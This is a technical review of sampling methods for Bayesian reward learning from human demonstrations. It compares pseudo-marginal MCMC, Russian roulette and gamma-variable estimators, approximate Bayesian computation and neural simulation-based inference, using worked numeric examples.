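Hoegerman and Losey report that, for the same number of outer steps, double MH took 20% longer than sampling or using the best trajectory. They measured this in their cup example, where a behavior is a single angle and a new one takes almost no time to simulate. On a robot arm, every inner step needs a new trajectory. With three demonstrations, 10,000 outer steps and 100 steps per inner chain, the repaired version simulates three million trajectories, compared with 1,000 for a designer who averages over a fixed library of that size. The extra time on a real robot could therefore be far more than 20%, depending on how long each simulation takes.

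These experiments date from 2023, and Hoegerman's thesis presents the same results. Bajgar, Abate and colleagues have since made Bayesian reward learning faster in a different way, in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024). They define the likelihood through Q-values, then sample the Q-values and compute the reward from them. This takes far less computation than proposing rewards and solving a planning problem for each. It also makes gradients easy to obtain, so they can use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampler that follows the slope of the posterior instead of proposing steps at random.

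## The case for pseudo-marginal MCMC

The exchange algorithm and double MH both simulate a person's behavior at every proposed θ′, and exchange is exact only if that simulation is exact. Pseudo-marginal MCMC does not need draws from the Boltzmann model. It runs ordinary Metropolis-Hastings with a random estimate in place of the likelihood, and it still targets the exact posterior if the estimate is never negative and is unbiased (right on average). Beaumont used the idea in statistical genetics in 2003, and Andrieu and Roberts analyzed it formally in 2009. Physicists had worked on the same problem since the mid-1980s in simulations of quantum chromodynamics, as Lyne, Girolami and colleagues (2013) recount in *On Russian Roulette Estimates for Bayesian Inference with Doubly-Intractable Likelihoods*.

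### Why the sampler must keep its estimate

Write L(θ) for the true likelihood and L̂(θ) for an estimate of it. The sampler stores one estimate along with the current θ. With a symmetric proposal, each step runs as follows:

1. Propose a new value θ′ near θ.
2. Compute a fresh estimate L̂(θ′).
3. Move to θ′ with probability min(1, a), where a = P(θ′) L̂(θ′) / [P(θ) L̂(θ)].
4. After a move, store L̂(θ′). Otherwise keep both θ and its old estimate.

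The proof treats the random numbers behind the estimate as part of the chain's state. Let u stand for those numbers, m(u) for their density and L̂(θ, u) for the estimate they produce. Define a joint distribution over θ and u:

P(θ, u | D) = P(θ) L̂(θ, u) m(u) / P(D)

This is a valid distribution because L̂ is never negative. Integrating over u replaces L̂(θ, u) with its average, L(θ), which leaves exactly the posterior of θ. Suppose we run Metropolis-Hastings on the pair (θ, u), proposing θ′ near θ and drawing u′ afresh from m. The target contributes a factor m(u′)/m(u) to the acceptance ratio, and the correction for the proposal contributes m(u)/m(u′). These cancel, leaving the rule in step 3. The chain therefore samples the pair correctly, and its values of θ follow the posterior. Biron-Lattes, Bouchard-Côté and Campbell (2021) give the proof in this form in *Pseudo-marginal inference for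 CTMCs on infinite spaces via monotonic likelihood approximations*.

Computing a fresh estimate for the current θ as well would keep one lucky estimate from counting for many steps, but the chain would generally have the wrong target because u would change without an acceptance test. Suppose θ is either 3 or 5 in the one-number example, with equal prior probability. The three demonstrations favor 5 over 3 by a factor of 1.22. Set L(3) = 1 and assume the sampler computes it exactly, while its estimate of L(5) is 0 or 2.44 with equal probability.

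From 3, the chain moves up whenever the estimate is 2.44, which happens with probability 0.5. If it stores that estimate, it moves back down with probability 1/2.44, or 0.41, and the long-run odds are 0.5/0.41 = 1.22, which is correct. If it redraws the estimate, half the time the new estimate is 0 and the chain always moves down. Otherwise it moves down with probability 0.41. The average probability of moving down is then 0.70, and the odds fall to 0.71, so the chain spends more time at 3, the less probable value, even though every estimate is unbiased.

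### The inverse of the normalizer

For K demonstrations, the pseudo-marginal method needs an unbiased estimate of 1/Z(θ)^K. Averaging over sampled trajectories gives an unbiased estimate of Z(θ), up to a constant, but the reciprocal of that average is a biased estimate of 1/Z(θ).

If ξ is a trajectory drawn from the Boltzmann model at θ and q is any normalized density over trajectories, then q(ξ)/exp(β R(ξ, θ)) is an unbiased estimate of 1/Z(θ). The product of K independent copies is an unbiased estimate of 1/Z(θ)^K. But Lyne and colleagues point out that anyone who can draw ξ exactly can run the exchange algorithm instead, so they build their estimate of 1/Z(θ) from estimates of Z(θ) alone.

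#### A geometric series with a random end

Let U be a number larger than Z(θ), and let κ = 1 − Z(θ)/U. The formula for a geometric series gives

1/Z(θ) = (1/U) × (1 + κ + κ² + κ³ + …)

Powers of κ are easier to estimate than the inverse. If Ẑ₁, Ẑ₂ and so on are independent unbiased estimates of Z(θ), the product (1 − Ẑ₁/U)(1 − Ẑ₂/U) is an unbiased estimate of κ², and a product of n such factors is an unbiased estimate of κⁿ.

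The series still has infinitely many terms, so the program cuts it off at random, as Chen and colleagues' sampler does. With Russian roulette, a method from particle-transport simulation, the program continues to each new term with probability q and otherwise stops. It divides the nth term by qⁿ to make up for the runs that stopped before reaching that term, so the estimate stays correct on average.

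In the one-number example at θ = 5, no behavior has an exponentiated reward above U = e⁵, or 148.4, and the true Z is 29.5. Take q = 0.8, and suppose that the program draws x = 0.9 and x = 0.3 and then stops. The factors are 1 − e^(−0.5) = 0.393 and 1 − e^(−3.5) = 0.970, and the sum is

1 + 0.393/0.8 + (0.393 × 0.970)/0.64 = 2.09

Dividing by 148.4 gives 0.014 as the estimate of 1/Z, whose true value is 0.034. Over many runs, the average is exactly right.

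With single uniform draws at θ = 5, the estimator has infinite variance for any q below 0.70, because rare long runs get enormous weights. At q = 0.8, a run uses four draws on average and gives an estimate with a relative variance (variance divided by squared mean) of 1.9. Three demonstrations require a product of three such estimates, which raises the relative variance to about 24. Averaging ten runs for each factor lowers it to 0.7 but takes about 120 draws per proposal.

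Every estimate in this example is positive because U exceeds the exponentiated reward of every behavior. For a robot, such a bound is usually far above Z. If a behavior consists of ten numbers like the one in this example, Z/U is about one ten-millionth, and the series needs roughly ten million terms. Rejection sampling uses the same bound and needs about as many attempts to draw one exact trajectory, so a designer who has the bound can run the exchange algorithm with similar computation.

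Biron-Lattes and colleagues keep their estimates nonnegative in another way, using a sequence of approximations that rises toward the likelihood. They take one approximation, choose a later increase in the sequence at random, divide it by the probability of choosing it, and add the result. They applied this to random processes with infinitely many states, such as epidemics, where including more states can only raise the computed probability. A normalizer Z doesn't meet this condition, because adding more trajectories raises the partial sum for Z and so lowers its inverse.

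One would need upper bounds on Z that keep falling. In the one-number example, dividing [0, 1] into equal cells and using the highest reward in each gives bounds of 148 with one cell, 80 with two and 52 with four. With ten numbers, four cells per dimension make over a million cells in total.

#### Negative estimates

A smaller U shortens the series but allows negative estimates. With U = 60 at θ = 5, about 18% of uniform draws have an exponentiated reward above U, so their factors are negative. If the first draw is 0.95 and the program then stops, the sum is 1 − 0.926/0.8 = −0.16. Lyne and colleagues cite a theorem by Jacob and Thiery that series of this kind cannot guarantee positive results unless the estimates of Z lie in a known bounded interval.

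The remedy, also from physics, is the sign correction that Chen and colleagues use. If sᵢ is the sign (+1 or −1) stored at step i, the posterior average of any quantity h(θ) is approximately

Σ sᵢ h(θᵢ) / Σ sᵢ

The signed weights undo the distortion from taking absolute values, so this ratio converges to the correct answer. They also increase its variance by a factor of about 1/r², where r is the average sign. If 5% of the stored signs are negative, r is 0.9 and the factor is 1.23; if 40% are negative, r is 0.2 and the factor is 25. At 50%, the denominator averages zero and the method fails.

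Estimating each demonstration's term separately makes this much worse, because the average signs multiply. If each estimate alone would give r = 0.9, ten together give 0.35 and thirty give 0.04, and the variance grows by factors of about 8 and 560. The chain's values of θ are also no longer draws from the posterior. It is unclear how a robot that plans for the worst reward among its posterior samples, as in *Inverse Reward Design*, should use a sample with negative weight. In a short run, the weighted fraction of samples below a threshold can decrease as the threshold rises, which makes the ends of a credible interval ambiguous.

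#### How well roulette worked

Lyne and colleagues tested the method on a 10 × 10 Ising model, which is small enough to compute the normalizer with a special matrix method. They had no tight upper bound, so they used a different series, which starts with the inverse of one estimate of Z and adds the change in that inverse each time they double both the number of samples and the number of intermediate distributions. They again used roulette to end the series. About 5% of the estimates were negative.

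The posterior mean was 0.2004, compared with 0.2008 from a long run with the computed normalizer. In 10,000 steps, the roulette sampler produced the equivalent of 2,538 independent samples, the exchange algorithm with exact draws 1,732, and the sampler with the computed normalizer 3,058. Roulette did better than exchange per step because extra computation can make its estimates less noisy. But exchange needed less computation per step, so the comparison does not show that roulette is faster.

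The method failed on a map of atmospheric ozone with 173,405 satellite measurements. The hard part of the likelihood was the determinant of a huge matrix. The available estimates of its logarithm varied too much, and numerical shortcuts left them slightly biased. The chain got stuck and never converged. An exact sampler exists in theory for this problem, but Lyne and colleagues suggest that the whole approach may be wrong for models of this kind.

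### A gamma variable for all K normalizers

A different construction removes the inverse before estimating anything. Give the chain an extra positive variable ν, drawn from a gamma distribution with shape K and rate Z(θ). The density of ν contains Z(θ)^K, which cancels the likelihood's 1/Z(θ)^K and leaves

P(θ, ν | D) ∝ P(θ) exp(β Σ R(ξᵢ, θ)) × ν^(K−1) e^(−νZ(θ))

Integrating over ν recovers 1/Z(θ)^K, so the posterior of θ is unchanged. The sampler now needs just one unbiased estimate of e^(−νZ(θ)) for all K demonstrations.

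A Poisson-type estimator supplies it. Let U again be an upper bound, this time on every estimate Ẑ. Draw a whole number N from a Poisson distribution with mean νU, and compute

(1 − Ẑ₁/U)(1 − Ẑ₂/U) … (1 − Ẑ_N/U)

For a given N, the average is (1 − Z/U)^N. Averaging c^N over a Poisson variable with mean μ gives e^(μ(c−1)), which here is e^(−νZ). The result always lies between 0 and 1. Walker proposed a scheme of this form in 2011, in which N and the sampled behaviors are part of the chain's state.

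In the one-number example at θ = 5, ν averages 3/Z for three demonstrations, and N then averages 15. At that value of ν, the estimate has a relative variance of about 3.5, compared with 24 for the roulette estimate with a similar number of draws. However, the sampler for the new estimate must move ν as well as θ. Walker's own sampler moves slowly. For a distribution of directions on a sphere, Lyne and colleagues kept only every tenth step from it and still obtained only 212 effective samples per 10,000 recorded steps, compared with 1,356 from their geometric series with roulette.

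Yang, Quiroz and colleagues (2022), in *A correlated pseudo-marginal approach to doubly intractable problems*, drop the requirement of a strict bound. They treat models with one normalizer for the whole data set, for which ν has an exponential distribution (a gamma with shape 1). In reward learning, this case corresponds to a sequence of corrections with a joint normalizer. Their estimator replaces U with a freely chosen constant. With the best constant, its relative variance is

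exp(σ²/M) − 1

where σ² is the variance of νẐ and M is the average number of estimates in the product. The same formula applies with the gamma variable. At θ = 5 and ν = 3/Z, σ² is 13.8, so 20 draws on average give a relative variance of about 1.

The best constant depends on the unknown Z, but using a separate estimate of Z instead causes no bias. The product can now be negative. Yang and colleagues derive a formula, under simplifying assumptions, for how often this happens, so a designer can set M to make negative products rare. No such formula exists for the roulette estimator.

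They compared the two on 10 × 10 Ising grids, using signed weights for both. With weak dependence between neighbors, their estimator produced 4.0 effective samples per second and roulette produced 2.0. With stronger dependence, the rates fell to 0.5 and 0.2. An approximate version produced 45.5 with weak dependence and 3.5 with stronger dependence. It computes exp(−νẐ − ½ν²Var(Ẑ)), which is positive, and is unbiased if Ẑ is normal with known variance. At the stronger setting, where Ẑ is heavily skewed, the approximate version gave a posterior mean of 0.441, compared with 0.433 from a long run of the exchange algorithm.

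### How noisy the estimate may be

When the chain stores an estimate far above the true likelihood, it rejects almost every proposal, because their estimates are low by comparison, and it stays where it is until it draws another overestimate. The ozone chain got stuck this way.

A simple model shows how quickly this becomes a problem. Suppose the error in log L̂ is normally distributed with the same variance at every θ, and the proposals come from the posterior itself, as in Murray and colleagues' first test. Noise in the estimates then causes every rejection.

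| Variance of log L̂ | Proposals accepted | Relative number of draws per proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 72% | 4 |
| 1 | 48% | 1 |
| 4 | 16% | 1/4 |
| 16 | 0.5% | 1/16 |

The last column assumes that the variance is inversely proportional to the number of draws. Reducing the variance from 1 to 0.25 takes four times as many draws and raises the acceptance rate by only half. Letting it rise from 4 to 16 saves three quarters of the draws, but the chain almost stops moving. Pitt and colleagues (2012) weighed computing time against the correlation between successive samples and found that a variance near 1 is roughly optimal. Doucet, Pitt and Kohn studied the same trade-off. Yang and colleagues extend the rule to estimates that can be negative by adding a penalty for mixed signs.

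For reward learning, the rule implies that the number of draws must grow with the square of K, the number of demonstrations. If a single draw's estimate of Z has relative variance c, an average of N draws has relative variance c/N. Raising that average to the power −K multiplies the error in its logarithm by K, so the variance of log L̂ is roughly K²c/N. Keeping this variance near 1 takes about K²c draws per proposal. The Poisson-type estimator also needs about this many, while the exchange algorithm needs K exact draws. At θ = 5 in the one-number example, the requirements are as follows.

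| Source of the draws | 3 demonstrations | 30 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, behavior is one number | 14 | 1,400 |
| Uniform, behavior is ten numbers | 98,000 | 9.8 million |
| Boltzmann model at θ = 4, ten numbers | 4 | 360 |
| Exact draws for the exchange algorithm | 3 | 30 |

The third row uses the importance distribution from the earlier example, which is not available on a robot. Here, a poor sampling distribution can make the chain stick but does not bias the posterior, whereas it would cause bias if the designer simply inverted the average.

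Yang and colleagues estimate Z for their Ising grids by annealed importance sampling. For trajectories, one could draw from a uniform distribution and then raise β in small steps from zero to its final value, taking a few Metropolis-Hastings steps at each level. At every increase, the program multiplies the trajectory's weight by the exponential of its reward times the increase in β. The average final weight is an unbiased estimate of Z divided by the volume of trajectory space, even if the chain is stopped long before it converges. Stopping early only makes the weights noisier, whereas in double MH it changes the posterior. The estimate is unbiased even if the steps never carry a trajectory from one side of an obstacle to the other, because some of the initial draws lie on each side.

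#### Sharing noise between steps

The acceptance rule uses only the ratio of two estimates, so noise they share cancels. Yang and colleagues split the random numbers in their estimator into blocks and replace only one block at each proposal. With 100 blocks, the logs of the current and proposed estimates are correlated at about 0.99. The variance of their difference is then 0.02 times the variance of one estimate, compared with 2 times for independent estimates, so in principle the chain tolerates estimates with a hundred times more variance.

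The practical gain is smaller. In one of their calculations, for a very noisy Ẑ, correlation lowered the best number of blocks from 295 to 195. Presumably this is partly because sharing random numbers does not prevent negative estimates. For noisy problems, they recommend starting with 100 blocks, an average of one estimate of Z per block, and at least 50 samples per estimate. That makes at least 5,000 samples per proposal, each of which may need its own annealing run. Yang and colleagues concede that these methods do not compete with methods that never estimate the normalizer in computing time. Haran and colleagues still say that efficient exact versions for intractable normalizers are very challenging to develop.

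### Inferring goals from unseen paths

Unbiased likelihood estimates have been more practical in research on inferring where people, drones or simulated agents are heading. The likelihoods there are hard to compute for a different reason.

Cusumano-Towner, Radul and colleagues (2017), in *Probabilistic programs for inferring the goals of autonomous agents*, model an agent as a randomized path planner. The planner grows a tree of random points from the start until one of them has a clear line to the goal, then shortens the path by local changes. It can restart several times and keep the shortest result. With one start and no refinement, its paths vary widely, and with ten starts and 1,000 refinement steps they settle near the best route. These settings therefore do a job similar to that of β. The probability that the planner produces a given path z for a given goal is

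p(z | goal) = ∫ p(u, z | goal) du

where u stands for the thousands of random choices inside the planner. Nobody can evaluate this integral exactly, but it is an ordinary average. The paper's "nested inference" algorithm samples plausible internal choices u from a distribution q, which a neural network can learn, and averages p(u, z | goal)/q(u). The result is unbiased and never negative, and the algorithm stores it for the current state, as the pseudo-marginal method requires. Its variance depends on how closely q matches the planner's true internal choices given the path, measured by the chi-square divergence.

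Their other algorithm, "cascading resimulation", avoids the estimate. Whenever it proposes a new goal, it also runs the planner to produce a new path to that goal. The unknown probability of the path then appears in both the target and the proposal and cancels, leaving how well each path fits the noisy observations of the agent's position. The algorithm is simple to program but wastes computation if most simulated paths fit the observations poorly.

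Cusumano-Towner and colleagues used cascading resimulation to infer the goal of a simulated drone near an enclosure. When the enclosure had an opening at the bottom, a drone that flew past it was probably heading somewhere outside. When they blocked that opening, the same path made a goal inside fairly probable, because the drone would have had to go around.

*Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past* (Chandra, Chen and colleagues, 2023) infers an agent's goal from a single snapshot of its position. The likelihood of the snapshot is a sum over every path the agent could have taken to that point and every path it could take from there to the goal. Lopez-Brau and colleagues had earlier simulated whole paths from possible starting points and discarded those that missed the observed position. On a 7 × 7 grid, this took more than 300,000 paths per goal.

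Chandra and colleagues get comparable results with 10 samples per goal by borrowing an idea from computer graphics, where programs trace rays of light backward from the camera. Their sampler starts at the observed position, so every path passes through it. It simulates the future forward to the goal and extends the past backward, favoring earlier positions from which the agent would probably have made the observed move. It stops extending the past at random, a technique called Russian roulette, and reweights the paths to keep the estimate unbiased. If possible starting points are rare, the sampler can also simulate paths forward from them, store those paths, and connect the backward path to them.

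Roulette causes no sign problem here because every path adds a nonnegative amount to the sum. The agent in the grid model follows the Boltzmann rule at each step, so each normalizer is a sum over only four moves. If the agent instead chose whole trajectories by the Boltzmann rule, the likelihood would again contain 1/Z for each goal, and path sampling alone would give an unbiased estimate of Z but not of 1/Z.

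## The case for likelihood-free inference from simulated behavior

The exchange algorithm, double MH and pseudo-marginal MCMC all start from a formula for the likelihood and work around the one factor that can't be computed. Likelihood-free inference needs no such formula, only a program that takes reward parameters θ and simulates the behavior of a person with those parameters. The learner runs it at many values of θ and favors those whose simulated behavior resembles what the person did. According to *Constructing Summary Statistics for Approximate Bayesian Computation* (Fearnhead and Prangle, 2010), the idea goes back at least to 1984, and population geneticists made it popular after 1999 because they could easily simulate family trees whose likelihoods they could not calculate.

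The program does not have to follow the Boltzmann rule. It could be a planner that searches three steps ahead, misses an obstacle or stops when a task takes too long. Such a planner is easy to program, but the probability that it produces a particular trajectory may be very hard to calculate.

Likelihood-free inference offers less for the Boltzmann model itself, because the difficulty of simulating whole trajectories exactly also limits the exchange algorithm. A designer who simulates them with a short Markov chain is in effect using that chain as the model of the person. Likelihood-free inference then gives an approximate posterior for people who behave like the chain, whereas double MH with the same chain samples a distribution that generally has no such interpretation.

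### Rejection ABC and ABC-MCMC

Approximate Bayesian computation (ABC) requires three choices: a summary S, which reduces a data set to a few numbers; a distance between summaries; and a tolerance ε. The simplest version, rejection ABC, repeats four steps:

1. Draw θ from the prior.
2. Simulate a data set W of K demonstrations by a person with those reward parameters.
3. Compute the distance between S(W) and the summary S(D) of the real demonstrations.
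4. Keep θ if the distance is at most ε, and otherwise discard it.

The values that survive are independent draws from

P_ε(θ | D) ∝ P(θ) × P(distance between S(W) and S(D) ≤ ε | θ)

The second factor, which replaces the likelihood, is the probability that a person with parameters θ would produce a summary within ε of the observed one. Fearnhead and Prangle rewrite the resulting approximate posterior as a weighted average of exact posteriors, one for every summary within the tolerance, with more weight on summaries that the simulator produces more often. The approximation therefore has two sources of error. The summary may discard information, and the tolerance mixes in posteriors for summaries other than the observed one.

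Most draws from a wide prior are rejected, so ABC-MCMC proposes θ′ near the current θ instead. It simulates a data set at θ′ and stays at θ if the simulated and observed summaries differ by more than ε. Otherwise, with a symmetric proposal, it moves to θ′ with probability min(1, P(θ′)/P(θ)). This is a pseudo-marginal sampler whose likelihood estimate is 1 if the summaries are within ε and 0 otherwise. The estimate is never negative, and its average is the probability that the summaries are within ε. The chain therefore samples P_ε without further error and without estimating the inverse of a normalizer.

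### Why feature totals are enough

The choice of summary is usually the weak point of ABC, but the Boltzmann model with a linear reward has an ideal one, the feature totals Φ(D). If β is the same for all K demonstrations, their likelihood, exp(β θ · Φ(D)) / Z(θ)^K, depends on them only through these totals. Two data sets with the same totals therefore give the same posterior, which makes the totals a sufficient statistic. Matching them loses no information about θ, and the ABC posterior approaches the exact one as ε goes to zero. The totals would no longer be sufficient if the reward were nonlinear in a way that they do not capture, or if β varied between demonstrations.

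In the one-number example, the summary is the sum of the three heights, 2.4. Rejection ABC draws θ uniformly from 0 to 20, simulates three heights and keeps θ if their sum is within ε of 2.4.

| Tolerance ε | Proposals kept | Posterior mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 92% | 10.7 | 5.4 |
| 0.3 | 34% | 7.8 | 4.4 |
| 0.1 | 9% | 6.3 | 3.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.9% | 6.2 | 3.4 |
| Exact posterior | – | 6.2 | 3.4 |

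At ε = 0.6, the accepted totals run from 1.8 to 3, the largest possible. A higher θ then always makes acceptance more likely, and the resulting posterior differs little from the prior. At ε = 0.1, the error is already small, and 1,000 draws take about 32,000 simulated behaviors.

Because the total is a sufficient statistic, the sampler can match it instead of the three heights, which saves a great deal of simulation. The sampler keeps one proposal in 109 when it matches the total, but would keep only about one in 49,000 if it had to match each height within 0.01.

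Dimitrakakis and Tziortziotis (2013), in *ABC Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a sufficient summary with zero tolerance gives exact posterior samples. They infer how an environment works rather than what a person wants, but the argument is the same. For positive tolerances, they assume that the log-likelihood changes by at most L per unit of distance between summaries. They bound the divergence between the exact and approximate posteriors by 2Lε plus the logarithm of the number of data sets within the tolerance. The logarithm is unnecessary, because that number multiplies the approximate likelihood equally at every θ and cancels when one normalizes the posterior. In the one-number example, L is 20, the largest possible θ, so the bound without the logarithm is 0.4 at ε = 0.01. This is very loose, since the two posteriors have nearly the same mean and standard deviation there.

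#### The number of features

Fearnhead and Prangle prove that, for a small tolerance ε, rejection ABC keeps a fraction of proposals proportional to ε^d, where d is the number of summary values, because the simulated values must fall inside a small d-dimensional box. Making the tolerance ten times smaller therefore takes ten times as many simulations with one summary value and a million times as many with six.

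The difficulty of matching simulated behavior depends on the number of totals to match, not on the length of the trajectory in itself. Ten heights that share one θ give one total, but if each height has its own θ, there are ten. At ε = 0.1, rejection ABC would then keep about one proposal in 19 billion. ABC-MCMC helps by staying near good values, but even at θ = 5 in every dimension, only one simulated data set in 2.7 million would match. A designer would have to accept a much larger tolerance and the bias that comes with it.

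Haran and colleagues found the same problem with far fewer features. They ran ABC-MCMC on two models with sufficient summaries and checked the samples with a diagnostic based on the slope and curvature of the log posterior. On a 30 × 30 Potts grid with four colors and one parameter, ABC passed the diagnostic at intermediate tolerances. At larger tolerances the samples were too inaccurate, and at smaller ones the sampler rejected too many proposals. On a two-parameter model of the Florentine marriage network, ABC failed at every tolerance they tried, while double MH passed with only three inner updates. They say it is an open question how useful ABC is compared with such specialized methods.

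For a Boltzmann model with a linear reward, the specialized methods have a clear advantage over ABC. The exchange algorithm uses the difference between real and simulated totals at every proposal, whereas ABC only checks whether they are close enough and discards nearly all of its simulations. Anyone who can simulate the model exactly would do better with exchange, which also has no tolerance to set.

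### Inferring rewards when only a summary survives

The case for ABC is stronger when the learner never sees the trajectory. Kangasrääsiö and Kaski (2017), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Summary Data*, give the example of Alice, who chooses her route to work partly for the scenery. They ask what an observer could infer about her taste in scenery from her commute time alone. Data are similarly incomplete when a sensor is blocked, when a company stores only totals, or when a website logs clicks but not eye movements.

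They derive three likelihoods for this setting. The exact one adds up the probabilities of all paths that could have produced the observed summary. The Monte Carlo version simulates paths at θ and averages the probability that each would give the observed summary. Each path's probability cancels because the simulator already draws paths in proportion to it. The ABC version simulates sets of summaries and measures how often they fall within a tolerance of the observed set, so it doesn't need a formula for the probability of a summary given a path.

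All three take a lot of computation, because every new θ requires solving a planning problem before the simulation can start. Kangasrääsiö and Kaski therefore evaluate the likelihood at a limited number of points and fit a smooth surface (a Gaussian process) to the results. They choose these points one after another to concentrate on promising regions.

Their first tests used grid worlds. A simulated agent starts at the edge and walks to the center, crossing two or three kinds of terrain that carry different penalties. The agent plans optimally instead of following the Boltzmann rule. The learner observes only each walk's starting point and number of steps. The 9 × 9 and 11 × 11 grids were small enough for the exact method, but the researchers still had to drop all walks longer than 12 steps, which left 97% and 93% of the data. Over 30 repetitions, the three methods showed no statistically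 significant difference in the error of the estimated rewards or in predictions of new walks. All three beat random guessing. On larger grids, only the two approximations were fast enough to run.

Thirty repetitions could easily miss a modest difference, and the comparison used the mean of each likelihood, not its width. The width is the more doubtful part of the ABC version. That version sets its tolerance to the lowest average discrepancy that the fitted surface predicts. This rule is practical, but the tolerance does not shrink to zero as the number of simulations grows, so the bias it causes remains.

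#### Menu search

The second test used data from people looking for an item in a drop-down menu. The data were the time from opening the menu to finishing the search, and whether the item was there. The model is a simulated user who learns by trial and error where to look next, and who loses reward for every millisecond spent. *Inferring Cognitive Models from Data using Approximate Bayesian Computation* (2016), an earlier study of the model, explains that inference is hard because each new set of parameters requires training the simulated user again.

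Kangasrääsiö and Kaski inferred a posterior over how long each glance lasts, how long it takes to select an item, and how likely the user is to remember the whole menu. They estimated that a glance lasts about 260 milliseconds, but were less certain about the other two quantities. The posterior also showed that longer glances with better memory give about the same search times as shorter glances with worse memory, a trade-off that a single best estimate would have hidden.

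At the most probable parameters, the model predicted an average of 980 milliseconds when the item was present, compared with 970 in the data, and 430 compared with 470 when it was absent. It did less well on eye movements, which the fit had not used, predicting 3.1 per search with the item present, while people made 2.2. Matching one summary of behavior does not guarantee that the simulated person arrives at it the way people do.

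Kangasrääsiö and Kaski themselves warn against using these approximations when full paths are available. The chance of simulating exactly the observed path can be arbitrarily small, which makes the Monte Carlo version impractical. ABC still works with a sensible distance and tolerance, but they expect it to be slower than specialized methods when the gradient of the likelihood can be computed. Most demonstrations to robots are full paths, for which ABC needs a good low-dimensional summary. The Boltzmann model with a linear reward provides one, but most other models of people do not.

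#### Learning the summary

Fearnhead and Prangle propose a way to construct a summary for such models. They prove that, as the tolerance shrinks, the exact posterior means are an ideal summary for estimating the parameters with small squared error. There is one mean per parameter, which keeps the number of values to match as low as possible. These means are unknown, but one can approximate them by drawing many values of θ, simulating data at each, and fitting a regression that predicts θ from features of the data. The fitted predictions serve as the summaries in an ordinary ABC run.

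This summary preserves the point estimate but not necessarily the width of the posterior. Two data sets can have the same posterior mean while one is much more informative than the other. ABC treats them alike and returns an average of their posteriors, so the robot may be less certain than it could be after a very informative demonstration.

### Noisy ABC

A positive tolerance generally spoils calibration, even with unlimited simulation. Fearnhead and Prangle repair this by adding random noise to the observed summary, drawn from the same distribution that the acceptance rule allows, and then running ABC as usual. In the one-number example with a tolerance of 0.3, this means replacing 2.4 with a number drawn uniformly between 2.1 and 2.7.

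P_ε is the exact posterior for a different experiment, one that adds random noise of size up to ε to the summary before reporting it. Ordinary ABC applies this posterior to the summary without noise, whereas noisy ABC adds the noise first, so the data match the model's assumption. Noisy ABC is therefore calibrated, apart from the error of a finite run.

This is calibration averaged over the noise as well as over the prior and the data. For a particular set of demonstrations, the posterior depends on the noise. In the example with ε = 0.3, the posterior mean can fall anywhere from 4.2 to 12.1 for the same three heights. Each of these posteriors is correct given the blurred total, but the robot already had the unblurred total.

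The repair matters most when a learner analyzes data in pieces and multiplies the results, as a robot might after each new demonstration. Suppose it matches every height xᵢ separately within ε. As long as the window around xᵢ lies inside [0, 1], the probability of a match is

P(|x − xᵢ| ≤ ε | θ) = [e^(θxᵢ) / Z(θ)] × (e^(εθ) − e^(−εθ)) / θ

The first factor is the exact likelihood. The second grows with θ, and with ε = 0.1 and the three heights 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, it moves the peak from 4.8 to about 5.3. If the person repeats the same three heights ten times, the exact posterior's standard deviation falls to about 1, but the approximation's peak stays at 5.3, and further repetitions make the robot more certain of this wrong value.

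Fearnhead and Prangle give a similar example in which the data come from a normal distribution with unknown variance σ² and the acceptance rule has variance τ. As the number of data sets grows, the ordinary ABC posterior converges to σ² − τ. The expected log-likelihood of noisy ABC peaks at the true parameter, so its posterior converges to the true value under standard conditions.

Noisy ABC is less accurate than ordinary ABC. With posterior means as summaries, a tolerance of ε increases the squared loss of noisy ABC in proportion to ε², but that of ordinary ABC only in proportion to about ε⁴. When the tolerance is chosen to balance this error against simulation noise, halving the extra loss in a problem with ten parameters takes about 64 times as many simulations with noisy ABC and 11 times as many with ordinary ABC. Fearnhead and Prangle recommend ordinary ABC for a single data set with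 few summaries, where the tolerance can be small, and noisy ABC for combining many data sets.

### Synthetic likelihood

Bayesian synthetic likelihood removes the tolerance. At each proposed θ′, it simulates a batch of data sets, computes the mean and covariance of their summaries, and uses the normal distribution with that mean and covariance as the likelihood of the observed summary. Haran and colleagues note that it seems to need less computation than ABC in some examples, but it is not asymptotically exact either, because real summaries are rarely normal.

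In the one-number example, the total of three heights has a long tail toward low values and cannot exceed 3. With unlimited simulations at every θ, synthetic likelihood gives a posterior mean of 6.1, close to the exact 6.2, but a standard deviation of 2.7 instead of 3.4, about a fifth too small. The error shrinks as K grows, because the total over many independent demonstrations is nearly normal, but robots usually have only a few demonstrations.

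### Neural simulation-based inference

ABC discards every simulation that falls outside its tolerance and starts over for each new person. Neural simulation-based inference uses all the simulations to train a network. Its most direct form is neural posterior estimation. The designer draws many values of θ from the prior, simulates behavior x at each, and trains a network that takes x and returns a probability density q(θ | x). Training minimizes the average of −log q(θ | x) over the simulated pairs. This average is smallest when q equals the exact posterior for every x, so a flexible enough network approaches the exact posterior as the number of simulations grows. The method needs no tolerance, and the network learns its own summary of the data.

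*Simulation-Based Inference* (2025) illustrates the idea with a thrown ball. From simulated throws, a network learns which angles could have produced a distance of 13 meters. The distribution over angles has two peaks because a low throw and a high one can land in the same place. A network with a flexible output can represent both peaks.

The main attraction is speed after training. According to *Neural Methods for Amortized Inference*, a 2024 review, inference with a trained network is several orders of magnitude faster than MCMC. Training may still take many simulations, which *Active Sequential Posterior Estimation for Sample-Efficient Simulation-Based Inference* (2024) describes as a common weakness, along with poor scaling to many dimensions. Networks trained on too few simulations can be overconfident, as Delaunoy, de la Brassinne Bonardeaux and colleagues point out in *Low-Budget Simulation-Based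 Inference with Bayesian Neural Networks* (2024).

#### Drivers

One of the larger applications to human behavior is in traffic research. *Active Simulation-Based Inference for Scalable Car-Following Model Calibration* (Kong, Zhang and Sun, 2026) infers how individual drivers follow the car ahead. Its simulator has five driving parameters, including desired speed and preferred time gap, and adds random acceleration to account for behavior that the car-following rule leaves out. A neural network takes 15 seconds of driving and returns a posterior over that driver's parameters in one pass.

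Kong and colleagues trained their network on 4,000 simulations from the prior and up to ten further rounds of 2,000, for a maximum of 24,000. In the one-number example, rejection ABC with a tolerance of 0.1 would keep about 2,260 of 24,000 simulations and would have to sort through them again for each new person. A network learns from all of them and can then be used for any number of people.

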